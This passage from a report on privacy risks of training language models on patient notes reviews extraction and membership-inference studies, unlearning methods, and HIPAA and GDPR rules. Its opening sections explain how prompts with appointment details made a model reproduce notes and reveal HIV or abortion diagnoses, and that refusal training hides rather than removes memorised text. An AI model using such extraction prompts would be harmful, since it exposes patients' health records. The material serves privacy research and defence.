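They then gave the model increasing amounts of information about a patient and had it write a note. At the lowest level, the tester knew only what an acquaintance might: age, gender, marital status, occupation and number of children. The second level added the patient's name, and the third added a list of medicines, excluding any that would reveal the diagnosis. The fourth level used appointment details that a billing clerk or a member of the household could know: the patient's name, date of birth, latest visit date, provider and practice location. The two highest levels added parts of the latest note, first the reason for the visit and then the account of the current illness.

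To separate memorisation from guessing, the researchers assembled 400 patients for each diagnosis, half with notes in the training data and half without. About half of each group had the diagnosis, and the groups were similar in age, sex and number of notes.

When the tester had only public details, an average of 4.8% of each generated note matched the patient's training notes in runs of 30 tokens or more. At the highest level, the average was 85.6%. The largest increase came when the appointment details were added, before the tester had seen any clinical text. At that level, 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least one matching run. These drew on an average of 2.81 different notes from the patient's history, so the details of one appointment could expose records of earlier visits.

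The table shows how well the generated notes revealed the diagnoses of patients in the training data. An AUROC of 0.91 for abortion means that, given one patient who had an abortion and one who did not, the outputs could be used to identify the right one 91% of the time, with ties counting as half.

| What the tester knew | Average AUROC, six diagnoses | Abortion | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public details | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
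| Public details and name | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Public details, name and medicines | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Appointment details | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Appointment details and reason for visit | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Appointment details, reason for visit and account of illness | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

With public details, the average score was the same for patients inside and outside the training data, so the model was at best guessing from demographics. With appointment details, the average was 0.22 higher for patients in the training data (0.29 higher for abortion and 0.32 for HIV). Depression was much harder to recover, at 0.58.

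These scores measure how accurate the disclosures were more than how often they happened. Ronaghi and colleagues calculated them only from outputs that mentioned the diagnosis. With appointment details, that was 76 of 200 outputs for abortion and 62 of 200 for HIV. The published figures imply that the model correctly disclosed HIV for about a third of the patients who had it, and abortion for somewhat more than half. Every output stating that a patient had HIV was correct. But nearly half the patients in the test had HIV, compared with 0.9% of all patients in the training data, and at that lower rate even a few false statements would make such a disclosure much less trustworthy.

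Much of the copied text was harmless. With appointment details, 36% of the matching tokens were template text, such as section headings and standard lists of symptoms the patient did not have. In the part of the note that reviews symptoms by body system, the figure was about 87.5%. Some passages appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. An audit that counts only matching tokens will therefore overstate the harm. Text about past illnesses and the current illness was mostly specific to the patient. Of the revealing passages found in only one patient's record, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes. This is consistent with copy-forward increasing memorisation, but the researchers did not compare this rate with the rate for passages the model had not memorised.

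Several of the study's choices made leaks more likely or more serious than they might be elsewhere. The notes still contained names and dates, which de-identification would try to remove, though people can sometimes be recognised from what remains. The researchers chose patients with sensitive diagnoses to study the worst harms. They tested a base model, which continues text and has not been further trained to answer questions or refuse requests. They reported results only for the model after its third pass through the notes, although its loss on unseen patients was lowest after the first (0.409, rising to 0.447). Stopping earlier would probably have reduced the leaks, but the paper does not show by how much.

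### Why other tests found less

An influential early test suggested that the risk was small. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, an older kind of language model, on the MIMIC-III hospital notes. Real names had already been removed, so the researchers inserted invented ones, then tested whether the model linked each name to that patient's conditions. For diagnosis codes, the model scored an AUROC of 0.61, well below the 0.93 they got by ranking conditions from most to least common. Adding the patient's name to every sentence of the training notes barely changed the result. The model also could not distinguish names that appeared in the notes from names that did not.

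BERT is built to fill in missing words and writes continuous text poorly. It is also much smaller than Qwen3.5-9B, and larger models generally memorise more. Only about 10% of the MIMIC notes that Lehman and colleagues considered included the patient's first or last name. In the family-medicine notes, the visit date, provider and practice location were part of a standard template, which gave the model a regular link between those details and the text that followed.

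The tests also used different prompts. Lehman and colleagues mostly supplied a name. When Ronaghi and colleagues supplied only a name and public details, their much larger model also revealed little. The strong results came from prompts with appointment details, which Lehman and colleagues never tried. This suggests that the choice of prompt explains a good part of the gap, but no study has changed the model, the notes and the prompt one at a time, so their separate contributions are unknown. Lehman and colleagues warned that models built to write text might leak more, and advised against releasing models trained on identifiable notes.

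Li and colleagues found a leak rate between these extremes. They fine-tuned Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, to suggest diagnoses from 10,000 inpatient records at Yale New Haven Health with identifying details left in. Its first suggestion was right for 54.8% of new patients, up from 48.6%. When they gave it the first 50 tokens of a training record, it reproduced a 30-token run from the rest 2.3% of the time. With the first 500 tokens, this rose to 28.2%. However, the model already scored 7.2% on the longer prompts before it was fine-tuned on these records, so some of the matches must be stock phrases or text repeated within a record.

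Li and colleagues counted 3,192 pieces of PHI across 10,000 outputs, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names. They also read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the originals and found 30 pieces of PHI that detection software had missed, although 23 were just the patient's gender. Another 98 details, such as alcohol use or a death in the family, fell outside the usual definition of PHI but could still be sensitive.

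Developers cannot avoid memorisation just by stopping training at the right moment. In Li and colleagues' experiment, memorisation had risen sharply by the third or fourth pass, but diagnoses for new patients kept improving until the seventh. Training for three more passes made the diagnoses worse and raised memorisation from 7.5% to 11.6%.

Results from membership tests vary even more. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested Llemr, a model that answers questions about patient records. The test scored 0.54, and it found only 1.5% of the training examples while wrongly flagging 1% of outside examples. Rewording the questions and answers made almost no difference, so an attacker would not need the exact text to get this weak signal. Llemr works from coded events such as laboratory tests and prescriptions,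 so the result is weak evidence about notes. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) applied a different test to small models fine-tuned on clinical notes. At the same 1% error rate, it found between 5.2% and 42.5% of the training examples, depending on the model.

A low score can also mean that the test was weak. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a model on written dialogues using a LoRA adapter. One membership test scored 0.51, close to chance, which would suggest the training data was safe. A stronger test, which compared the model with another trained the same way on different dialogues, scored 0.86. Differential privacy lowered this second score to 0.69 or less, depending on the privacy budget. If a hospital reports only a near-chance result from a simple test, it has therefore given weak evidence that its training data is safe.

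### Refusals and output filters

Most people use models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Ronaghi and colleagues expect that this training could stop a model from continuing a patient's note, but say it could also make the model more responsive to requests for private details. They tested neither possibility. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which used books instead of notes in its tests, concluded that "alignment hides memorization rather than removing it".

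Ordinary fine-tuning also leaves much of the memorised text in place. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Meditron, a medical model, on exam questions and compared the passages from clinical guidelines that it could reproduce before and after. Of the passages that either version reproduced, both reproduced 62% to 87%, depending on the length of the prompt. Refusal training may protect patients while a hospital controls how people use the model, but it protects them much less once someone else has the weights and can train the model again.

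An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it. The simplest kind blocks text that matches a protected document. *PSM* (2025), a study of hidden instructions in prompts, found that such a filter was much less effective when users asked for a translation or paraphrase. A filter for runs of training text would also miss a sentence that disclosed a patient's HIV diagnosis in new words, and it would block a lot of harmless template text.

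A second language model can instead act as a filter, judging whether an answer reveals something it should not. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tested this on AI agents that keep information from earlier sessions. The filter suppressed disclosures when it was told exactly what the recipient was allowed to know, but it also increased refusals on legitimate tasks. A hospital would have to supply this kind of information for every request, since Keller's doctor needs to read about her bleed and a billing clerk may not.

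### Deleting a patient from a trained model

Patients may withdraw consent or ask a hospital to erase their data. Whether such a request also covers a trained model under European law depends partly on whether the model itself counts as personal data. Unlearning methods adjust a model's weights so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data, without retraining it from scratch.

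In *AMNESIA*, Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) tested four common unlearning methods on a medical model. They trained Llama 3 on 8,820 published, de-identified patient descriptions and on questions about them, then tried to make it forget between 5% and 25% of the patients. They used a scale from 0 to 1 to score both forgetting and the accuracy of answers about the remaining patients.

When the patients to remove were chosen at random, two methods, RMU and SimNPO, kept accuracy on factual questions above 0.9 but scored below 0.15 for forgetting. After either method, the model still revealed facts from the removed patients' notes when asked new questions about those patients. A third method, KL-Min, scored above 0.9 for forgetting because it damaged the model so badly that it mostly repeated the same token. The fourth, GradDiff, kept the model usable for smaller removals but made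 it unusable when removing 20% of patients. When GradDiff removed 5% of patients, the model still reproduced their disease terms about as often as it did after RMU.

Forgetting improved when all the removed patients had the same disease, but the model then lost knowledge about other patients with that disease. As RMU and SimNPO removed more cancer patients, accuracy for the remaining ones fell from about 0.83 to 0.37, while accuracy for people with other diseases stayed above 0.9. The largest removal was extreme, covering 2,205 of the 2,669 cancer patients. The smallest covered 441, so the study does not show what happens when one patient asks for deletion, which a hospital is more likely to face.

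*Parameter-Efficient Token Embedding Editing for Clinical Class-Level Unlearning* (Ait Hou, Borad and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on an easier problem. Changing 0.19% of a clinical model's weights made it almost entirely stop predicting a chosen category. This method removes a label shared by many patients, but it doesn't help one person who wants their own notes removed.

A model may still contain information that its answers suggest it has forgotten. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) recovered supposedly forgotten material from models' internal calculations and proposed a method that targets those calculations directly. Forgotten material can also return by accident. Hospitals that run models on their own computers often round the weights to lower precision to save memory, and unlearning may change a weight so slightly that rounding undoes the change. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that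 this can restore 80% or more of the forgotten knowledge. A newer method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) held up better. After similar rounding, the model still reproduced little of the removed text, although it recovered some facts from news articles. Neither rounding result comes from patient notes.

The dependable way to remove a patient's notes from a model is to retrain it without them, starting from a version that was not trained on any of the notes. This may be affordable for a hospital that adapts an existing model. Ronaghi and colleagues' training took about 71 hours on four graphics processors. Retraining a model built from scratch, such as Lang1, would cost far more. A hospital could collect deletion requests and retrain every few months, but it could not change copies of the old weights it had already given to others.

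## What HIPAA allows a hospital to do with notes

HIPAA lets a hospital train a model on its own patients' notes without asking the patients, if the purpose is to improve its own care. The rules are stricter when the notes, or a model that may have memorised them, go to someone else. To sell the model, or let a vendor use the notes to build a product, the hospital will usually have to de-identify the notes first or get each patient's signed permission.

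Most of these rules are in the Privacy Rule, a regulation that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued under HIPAA and enforces through its Office for Civil Rights. The Privacy Rule sets a minimum, so stricter state laws still apply. A separate federal regulation protects records from addiction treatment programmes.

### Who has to comply

The Privacy Rule applies to "covered entities", which are health plans, clearinghouses that convert billing data between formats, and providers that send bills or similar transactions electronically. Nearly every US hospital is a covered entity. The rule also applies to their business associates, which are outside companies that handle PHI for them, such as a transcription service or a cloud host. A developer that sells software to a hospital but never has access to the hospital's PHI is not a business associate.

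HIPAA usually stops applying when patients hand over their own records. If Keller downloads the note of 12 March and pastes it into a consumer chatbot, the chatbot's developer is not working for her hospital, so only the developer's privacy policy, consumer protection law and state law limit what it does with the note. HIPAA would apply if the hospital offered the same chatbot to its patients under a contract with the developer.

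More records may soon leave HIPAA's protection in this way. In November 2026, HHS issued a revised Privacy Rule that gives hospitals 15 days instead of 30 to answer a patient's request for records, according to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026). It also provides for free transfers to "personal health applications", consumer apps that no covered entity or business associate runs. The rule takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice to Congress from the Government Accountability Office. Hospitals then have another 180 days to comply.

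### Five routes for one proposal

Suppose Keller's hospital wants to fine-tune a model to draft discharge summaries, using several years of its own notes. HIPAA offers five main routes.

| Route | Notes the hospital may use | Approval HIPAA requires | Sharing or selling the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment and health care operations | Identifiable notes, limited to what the task needs | None from outside the hospital | Risky if the model can reproduce notes |
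| Patient authorisation | Identifiable notes of patients who signed | Each patient | As far as the signed form allows |
| Research with a waiver | Identifiable notes that a board approves | A review board or privacy board | Risky if the model can reproduce notes |
| Limited data set | Notes without names and other direct identifiers, but with dates | A signed data use agreement | As far as the agreement allows, and no sale of PHI |
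| De-identified notes | Notes that pass one of two legal tests | None, or a qualified expert | No HIPAA limit |

The last column involves some interpretation, because HHS wrote the Privacy Rule for records and has never defined when a model's weights count as PHI. Health information is PHI if there is a reasonable basis to believe that someone could use it to identify the patient. The model that Ronaghi and colleagues trained reproduced passages from patients' notes when given appointment details, so a hospital that gave such a model to another company could well be disclosing PHI. In the preamble to a security regulation it proposed in January 2025, HHS wrote that HIPAA protects electronic PHI in the AI training data and prediction models that a covered organisation holds. HHS evidently thinks a model can contain PHI, but it gave no test for how much a model must memorise before it does.

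### Training a model for the hospital's own use

A hospital may use protected health information (PHI) without the patient's permission for treatment, payment and "health care operations". Putting Keller's note in a prompt to help her own doctor treat her counts as treatment. Tuning a model on her note to improve summaries for later patients fits better under operations, which include quality assessment and improvement.

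The Privacy Rule treats a quality study as research rather than operations if its main purpose is to produce generalisable knowledge. A team can rely on operations to tune the summariser to reduce errors on its own wards, but if it sets out to establish whether preference training reduces hallucinations in hospitals generally, it is doing research, even if it uses the same notes and code. Hospitals often want both, so the team has to decide which purpose comes first before it starts.

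The permission also does not extend easily to other hospitals. A hospital may disclose PHI for another covered entity's quality work only if both have, or had, a relationship with the patient and the information concerns that relationship. A hospital that never treated Keller could not receive her note on this basis. The law firm Morgan Lewis cautions in a guide to using health data in AI that calling a project "quality improvement" does not make every use of PHI permissible.

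HIPAA protects most notes equally, however sensitive they are. The Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026) identifies an exception for psychotherapy notes, which a hospital generally needs the patient's written authorisation to disclose. These are a therapist's notes on the content of counselling sessions, and they qualify only if the therapist keeps them separate from the rest of the record. An ordinary progress note that mentions Keller's depression, or a discharge summary from a psychiatric ward, can go into the training set like any other note.

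### Permission from patients or a research board

A hospital can use identifiable notes for almost any purpose described in a signed authorisation, including building a commercial product. The form must specify the information, who will disclose it, who will receive it, what it is for and when the permission ends. It must also state that patients can withdraw their permission and, if applicable, that the hospital will be paid for the information.

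Few hospitals could collect signed authorisations from several hundred thousand past patients. The patients who signed might also differ from the rest, and those who had died or become too ill to respond would be underrepresented in the training data. Authorisation suits a smaller project better, such as recording 200 visits to test a new tool.

Withdrawal does not undo what the hospital has already done in reliance on the form. If Keller withdraws after training ends, the hospital must make no new uses of her note, but the Privacy Rule does not explicitly require it to retrain the model. Under HIPAA, patients can ask to see their records or have them corrected, but they have no general right to have them erased.

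For research, an institutional review board (a committee that protects research participants) or a similar privacy board can waive authorisation. The board must find that the project poses no more than minimal risk to privacy, and that it could not practicably be done without the waiver or without PHI. To show the risk is minimal, the researchers need plans to protect the identifiers and to destroy them as early as the research allows, and a written promise not to reuse or disclose the PHI except in a few permitted ways.

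A project that tunes a summariser on old notes could meet these conditions. Selling the model would be harder to justify. If the model can reproduce Keller's note, the researchers have not really destroyed the identifiers, and giving the weights to a buyer may break their promise not to disclose PHI. The board could ask for an extraction test before any release, although the Privacy Rule doesn't mention one.

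### Limited data sets

A limited data set is PHI from which the hospital has removed 16 kinds of direct identifier, including names, street addresses, telephone numbers and medical record numbers. Dates, ages, towns and ZIP codes may stay. The hospital must also remove these identifiers for the patient's relatives, employers and household members, which matters in free text because a note may give a daughter's name and telephone number.

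For training, the advantage is that the dates in Keller's note could stay, and with them the week she spent without warfarin.

The hospital can use or share a limited data set only for research, public health or health care operations, and the recipient must sign a data use agreement. The agreement sets out who may use the data and for what, and bars them from identifying or contacting patients. HIPAA does not require a review board to approve the sharing, though other research rules or the hospital's own policy may. The notes are still PHI, so a company that receives them for a study cannot simply keep them to train its next product.

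### De-identified notes and the two legal tests

Once notes meet the legal standard for de-identification they are no longer PHI, and as far as HIPAA is concerned the hospital can publish them, sell them or train any model on them. It can meet the standard in two ways. One is Safe Harbor, which requires it to remove 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient or the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

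- names
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a postcode if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people
- dates directly related to the person, except the year, and any age over 89
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
- vehicle identifiers and device identifiers, including serial numbers
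- web addresses and IP addresses
- biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voiceprints, and full-face photographs or similar images
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The list applies to free text as well as to coded fields. Keller's note might come out like this:

> [Name], 71, retired church organist. Atrial fibrillation. Stopped warfarin [date] after stomach bleed. Restarted [date] at 3 mg daily, down from 5 mg. No further bleeding. Allergies: penicillin (rash). Repeat clotting test in one week.

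The week without the drug is lost, but her age and occupation, which might identify her, remain.

Safe Harbor's second condition, which covers such cases, is that the hospital must not have actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information, alone or with other information, to identify the patient. HHS's de-identification guidance describes actual knowledge as clear and direct knowledge, and gives the example of a record that lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university. If the hospital's privacy officer knows that Keller's town has only one retired church organist, the hospital would probably fail the condition by leaving the phrase in. Knowing that researchers have re-identified people in other data sets would not, by itself, count as actual knowledge. A hospital can therefore satisfy Safe Harbor even if a determined outsider could identify some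 of its patients.

The other way is Expert Determination. Someone with suitable knowledge of statistical and scientific methods must determine that there is a very small risk that an expected recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results. HHS requires no particular degree and sets no number for "very small". The expert can consider who will receive the data and how they will protect it, and may approve notes with details that the hospital would have to remove under Safe Harbor. For example, software might shift all of Keller's dates by the same random number of days, which keeps the seven-day gap.

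Replacing names with codes is not enough to de-identify a note, since anyone with the key can reverse the process. Morgan Lewis calls it a common misconception that coding is enough. A hospital may still attach a code to a de-identified note so that it can trace the note back to the original, and claim checkers and cleaned summaries depend on this ability. The hospital must not derive the code from information about the patient or disclose how to reverse it.

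Both tests apply to the data, not the software that processes it. Whether software finds enough of the identifiers in real notes is a separate, practical question. A hospital that has already trained a model on identifiable notes might ask an expert to assess the model itself, though HHS has given no guidance on how to do that.

### Limits on quantity and payment

Under the minimum necessary rule, a hospital that uses identifiable notes or a limited data set must generally make reasonable efforts to use no more PHI than the purpose requires. The rule applies to tuning under health care operations, and a hospital must specifically justify using entire medical records. Disclosures to a provider for treatment and uses that the patient has authorised are exempt.

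For a discharge summariser, the team can easily justify using notes from the hospital stay and the finished summary. To use ten years of earlier clinic notes, it needs a better reason than the hope that more data will help. The Privacy Rule has no formula for deciding how much data is necessary, so a small trial comparing models trained on more and less of the record would be useful evidence. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026), Paula Stannard, the director of the Office for Civil Rights, said in April that the office was considering changes to the minimum necessary standard.

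HIPAA also bars a hospital from selling PHI without the patients' authorisation. A sale is a disclosure for which the hospital receives something of value from the recipient, directly or indirectly, and HHS has explained that this need not be money. For research, a hospital can charge a reasonable fee for preparing and sending the data, but it cannot make a profit.

*Dinerstein v. Google* raised questions about both dates and payment. The University of Chicago's medical centre gave Google hospital records from 2009 to 2016 for research on predicting events such as readmission. The records omitted names and similar identifiers but included dates of service and free-text notes. Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, sued in 2019. He argued that Google could match the dates with location data from people's phones, and that the university had in effect sold the records, because it received a licence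 to use the resulting models.

The records contained exact dates, so they could not meet Safe Harbor, though a limited data set may include such dates. The university's agreement prohibited Google from identifying patients. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the dismissal of Dinerstein's case because he had not shown a concrete injury, since he did not allege that Google had identified him or tried to. The court did not decide whether Google's other data made the dated notes identifiable, or whether a licence to a model counts as payment for PHI. Hospitals that share notes in return for access to the finished model still face the second question.

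### What a vendor's contract must authorise

Most hospitals would use an outside vendor to tune the summariser, and would need a business associate agreement before sending the vendor any PHI. The agreement must define what the vendor may do with the PHI. It must also require safeguards and reports of breaches, bind subcontractors to the same restrictions, and make the vendor return or destroy the PHI when the contract ends, if feasible. If the vendor has trained a model on identifiable notes, the contract should also specify who keeps the weights.

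In general, the agreement cannot let a vendor use PHI in ways the hospital could not. One exception is use for the vendor's own management and administration. Another is data aggregation, in which a vendor combines PHI from several clients to produce analyses for those clients' operations. For example, a vendor could compare readmission rates across ten hospitals. Morgan Lewis warns that permission to aggregate data may not cover using it for broader AI development.

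De-identifying notes is itself a use of PHI. Under HHS guidance, a vendor acting as a business associate may do it only if its agreement with the hospital allows it. Once de-identified, the notes are no longer PHI, and the vendor can use them to improve products it sells to other customers, unless the contract or another law prevents it. A sentence in the agreement allowing the vendor to "de-identify PHI and use the resulting data for any lawful purpose" would be enough, and HIPAA does not require anyone to ask or tell the patients.

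Using identifiable notes to improve the vendor's own product is much harder to justify. A vendor that tunes a copy of the model for use only at Keller's hospital is working for the hospital, but one that adds her note to the training data for a product it sells nationwide is mainly benefiting itself. The vendor might argue that product improvement is part of its management and administration, but HHS has not endorsed such a broad reading, and a hospital that accepts it takes a legal risk. Morgan Lewis suggests that hospitals restrict training on PHI in their agreements, define permitted uses in more detail, and reserve the right to audit the vendor.

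### The Dayton Children's lawsuit

A lawsuit over an AI documentation tool in Ohio shows why the contract matters. The tool, made by Abridge, records a medical visit and drafts the clinician's note. WHIO's *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026) reports that a mother using the name Jane Doe sued the hospital in federal court in November 2026, alleging that it had recorded her children's visits without meaningful consent. She alleges that nobody told the family before or during the visits that the tool was recording.

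Van Alstin (2026) reports in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* that the complaint also alleges that the recordings went to Abridge's servers, where the company used them to improve its products, and that the hospital did not properly obtain parents' consent for this. Doe's children had received mental health and emergency care at the hospital. She wants the court to stop the hospital using the tool and to award damages. The hospital told Van Alstin that it strongly disputes the allegations, and described the technology it uses as secure and HIPAA-compliant. Van Alstin reports that the case has class-action status, while WHIO reports only that Doe filed it as a class action.

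HIPAA allows a hospital to use a vendor to help write notes without patient consent, provided there is a business associate agreement. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA itself, which is enforced by HHS and state attorneys general. But they can sue under other laws, such as limits on recording conversations, and a hospital that complies with HIPAA could still lose because those laws may require the patient's consent.

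The more serious allegation under HIPAA is that Abridge used the recordings to improve its products. If it did, the legality depends on whether the agreement let it de-identify them and whether it did so before training. Audio is difficult to de-identify under Safe Harbor, which requires removing voiceprints. A vendor could instead train on transcripts with the identifiers removed, or rely on an expert's determination.

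Medical Daily's *AI Scribes Are Now Recording Millions of Doctor Visits* (2026) describes a similar suit against Sharp HealthCare in California over consent to recording. In Pennsylvania, a class action that also concerns Abridge alleges that health-care providers' use of AI violates the state's wiretapping law, according to O'Brien's *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (2026). A Washington judge ruled that patients are not entitled to the recordings because he or she considered the audio administrative material comparable to handwritten notes, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. If other courts agree, a patient could find it harder to learn what a vendor's training data contained.

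### Pooled records at Epic

De-identification also makes very large shared data sets possible. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, runs Cosmos, a collection of records from 310 health systems covering more than 300 million patients. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a family of models trained on the records of 118 million of those patients. These records contained 115 billion medical events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory results, arranged in time order. Comet simulates a patient's possible future by predicting one event after another. Across 78 tasks, it generally matched or beat models built for each task.

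Waxler and colleagues describe the Cosmos records as de-identified, which suggests that their use relied on de-identification rather than patient authorisation or a research waiver. It is unclear from this description whether Epic used Safe Harbor or Expert Determination. The models depend on the order of events and the time between them, and these details are easier to keep under Expert Determination because Safe Harbor bans exact dates.

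If the records meet either test, HIPAA would let Epic sell Comet to anyone. But Epic allows only health systems that contribute records to use Cosmos data and the tools built on it. A council elected by the participating health systems governs the collection. Epic trained Comet on coded events rather than clinical notes, so it did not have to find every identifier in free text. Comet therefore does not show that pooling notes on the same scale would be equally safe or lawful.

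### Rules that may change

HIPAA's Security Rule governs how organisations protect electronic PHI, including PHI in a training set or a log of prompts. Stannard holds that the rule applies to AI as it does to any other technology. The risks her office identified include leaks, deliberate corruption of data, and exposure of PHI to a vendor that has no business associate agreement.

In January 2025 HHS proposed a stricter version of the HIPAA Security Rule. Drummond Group's *The HIPAA Security Rule Delay Shouldn’t Change Your Compliance Obligations* lists its main requirements, including encrypting all electronic PHI, using multi-factor authentication, scanning for weaknesses every six months, and keeping an inventory of technology. The hospital would have to list the summariser's training servers in that inventory and encrypt the stored notes.

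The proposal is still not law. HHS received nearly 5,000 comments and postponed its target for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that the new date is a planning estimate, not a deadline, and that hospitals must meet the existing rule in the meantime. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) suggests that HHS will probably adopt only the less controversial parts. The EHR Association, which represents software makers, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that the proposal would require encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any.

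In December 2025, HHS also requested information on how to speed up the use of AI in clinical care, and it received more than 7,000 comments. The HIPAA Journal's *HHS Provides Update on its Artificial Intelligence RFI* reports that respondents wanted better coordination between HHS agencies, help setting up governance, and guidance on which tools work well. The steps HHS described in reply include a project to develop AI agents that manage heart disease and a competition for tools to help caregivers, but none of them changes when a hospital may train on notes.

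One response came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group unrelated to Epic Systems, which submitted an excerpt from its report on health privacy. The report recommends requiring a patient's explicit consent before anyone de-identifies their data to develop an AI system (EPIC, 2026). This would rule out de-identification without consent, the route vendors now find most useful, and leave hospitals with the same problem of collecting signatures from hundreds of thousands of people.

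## What the GDPR and European and UK health data law require

A hospital in the European Union can also train a summariser on its patients' notes without asking each patient, but it needs two legal grounds, and the second usually depends on national law. Notes that satisfy HIPAA's Safe Harbor may still be personal data in Europe, and a model trained on them may be too. If either is personal data, patients have rights that HIPAA does not give them, including a limited right to have their data erased.

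The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It does not cover the dead, though national rules on medical secrecy often do. Here the hospital is the controller, because it decides why and how to use the data. A vendor that tunes the model only on the hospital's instructions is a processor, and needs a contract similar to a business associate agreement. If the vendor also uses the notes for its own product, it becomes a controller and needs its own legal grounds.

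### The lawful basis and the health data exception

Every use of personal data needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6, such as consent, a task in the public interest, or the controller's legitimate interests. Article 9 prohibits the use of health data unless one of ten exceptions also applies. The table shows the likely combinations for the summariser.

| What the hospital does with the notes | Likely basis under Article 6 | Likely exception under Article 9 |
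|---|---|---|
| Puts Keller's note in a prompt to draft her own summary | Public task, or legitimate interests for a private hospital | Providing health care |
| Tunes the summariser for its own wards | Public task, or legitimate interests for a private hospital | Managing health services, or ensuring the quality and safety of care |
| Studies whether tuning reduces hallucinations in general | Public task, or legitimate interests for a private hospital | Scientific research |
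| Builds a product to sell | Legitimate interests | Explicit consent, or research if the work qualifies |

Apart from explicit consent, these exceptions mostly depend on an EU or national law that permits the use and sets safeguards. Member states may also add their own conditions for health data, so a project that is lawful in one can be unlawful in another.

Germany's Health Data Use Act, as enacted in 2024, lets hospitals reuse records they already hold, without consent, for quality assurance and patient safety, medical research, and statistics. They must pseudonymise the data, and anonymise it as soon as the purpose allows. A German hospital could plausibly tune a summariser of clinical notes for its own wards on this basis. The Act generally forbids disclosure to third parties without the patient's consent or another legal permission, so the hospital would generally need one of these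 to pass the notes to a company building its own product.

A private hospital that relies on legitimate interests must pass a three-part test. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the authorities that enforce the GDPR, sets out the test in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). First, the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Second, the hospital must need the data to pursue that interest, with no less intrusive way available. Third, the patients' interests and rights must not outweigh the hospital's interest.

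The second part may be the hardest for a summariser. In the experiments described earlier, a strong general model with a good prompt invented less information than a smaller model fine-tuned on doctors' summaries. A hospital that could use the general model would need evidence that fine-tuning on several years of notes achieves something prompting does not.

### Purpose, quantity and research

Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, a hospital that collected notes to treat patients may not reuse them for an incompatible purpose. Whether tuning a model on the notes is compatible depends on factors such as how closely the tuning relates to care, how sensitive the data is, how it could affect patients, and what safeguards are in place. The EDPB says authorities should expect developers to describe the type of model, what it will do, and whether they plan to use it internally or sell it. A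 hospital that tunes a summariser for its own wards and later decides to license it would have to assess the purpose again.

The GDPR treats scientific research more favourably, presuming that it is compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected if the researchers apply the safeguards in Article 89. These include limiting the data, for example by pseudonymising it, and using data that no longer identifies anyone if that is enough for the study. National law may also restrict some patient rights where they would seriously impair the research. Under HIPAA, by contrast, research faces stricter rules than a hospital's own operations.

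The GDPR's articles do not define scientific research, but its preamble favours a broad reading that includes privately funded work. In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) for consultation. A hospital that tunes a model only to save its doctors time would struggle to call the work research under any sensible definition.

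Data minimisation limits how much data the hospital can use, and it has none of the exemptions in HIPAA's minimum necessary rule. The EDPB advises authorities examining a model to ask whether the developer considered using anonymous or pseudonymised data and, if it chose not to, why. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) also suggests replacing some or all real data with synthetic data where feasible.

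This does not require a hospital to remove everything. If training the summariser requires the week-long interval between stopping and restarting warfarin, the hospital can keep it but should record why. Keeping Keller's name or her former job would be harder to justify.

Article 35 also requires the hospital to carry out a data protection impact assessment before training starts, because the project uses health data on a large scale. The assessment describes the project, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to patients and the measures against them. If a high risk remains, the hospital must consult its data protection authority before training. For a summariser, a useful assessment would cover who can query the model, what an extraction test recovered, and how long the system keeps prompts.

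Unlike HIPAA, the GDPR also generally requires the hospital to inform patients such as Keller before it uses their data for a further purpose.

### Why Safe Harbor notes may still be personal data

The Safe Harbor version of Keller's note still describes a 71-year-old retired church organist with a stomach bleed. Under HIPAA, those details matter only if the hospital actually knows that someone could identify her from them. Recital 26, in the GDPR's preamble, sets a wider test for anonymity. It covers all the means that the hospital or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify someone, directly or indirectly, including by singling the person out, given factors such as cost, time and available technology. A neighbour who knows the organist could recognise her from the note without any technology, so it would probably remain personal data even if nobody at the hospital knew how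 rare her former job was.

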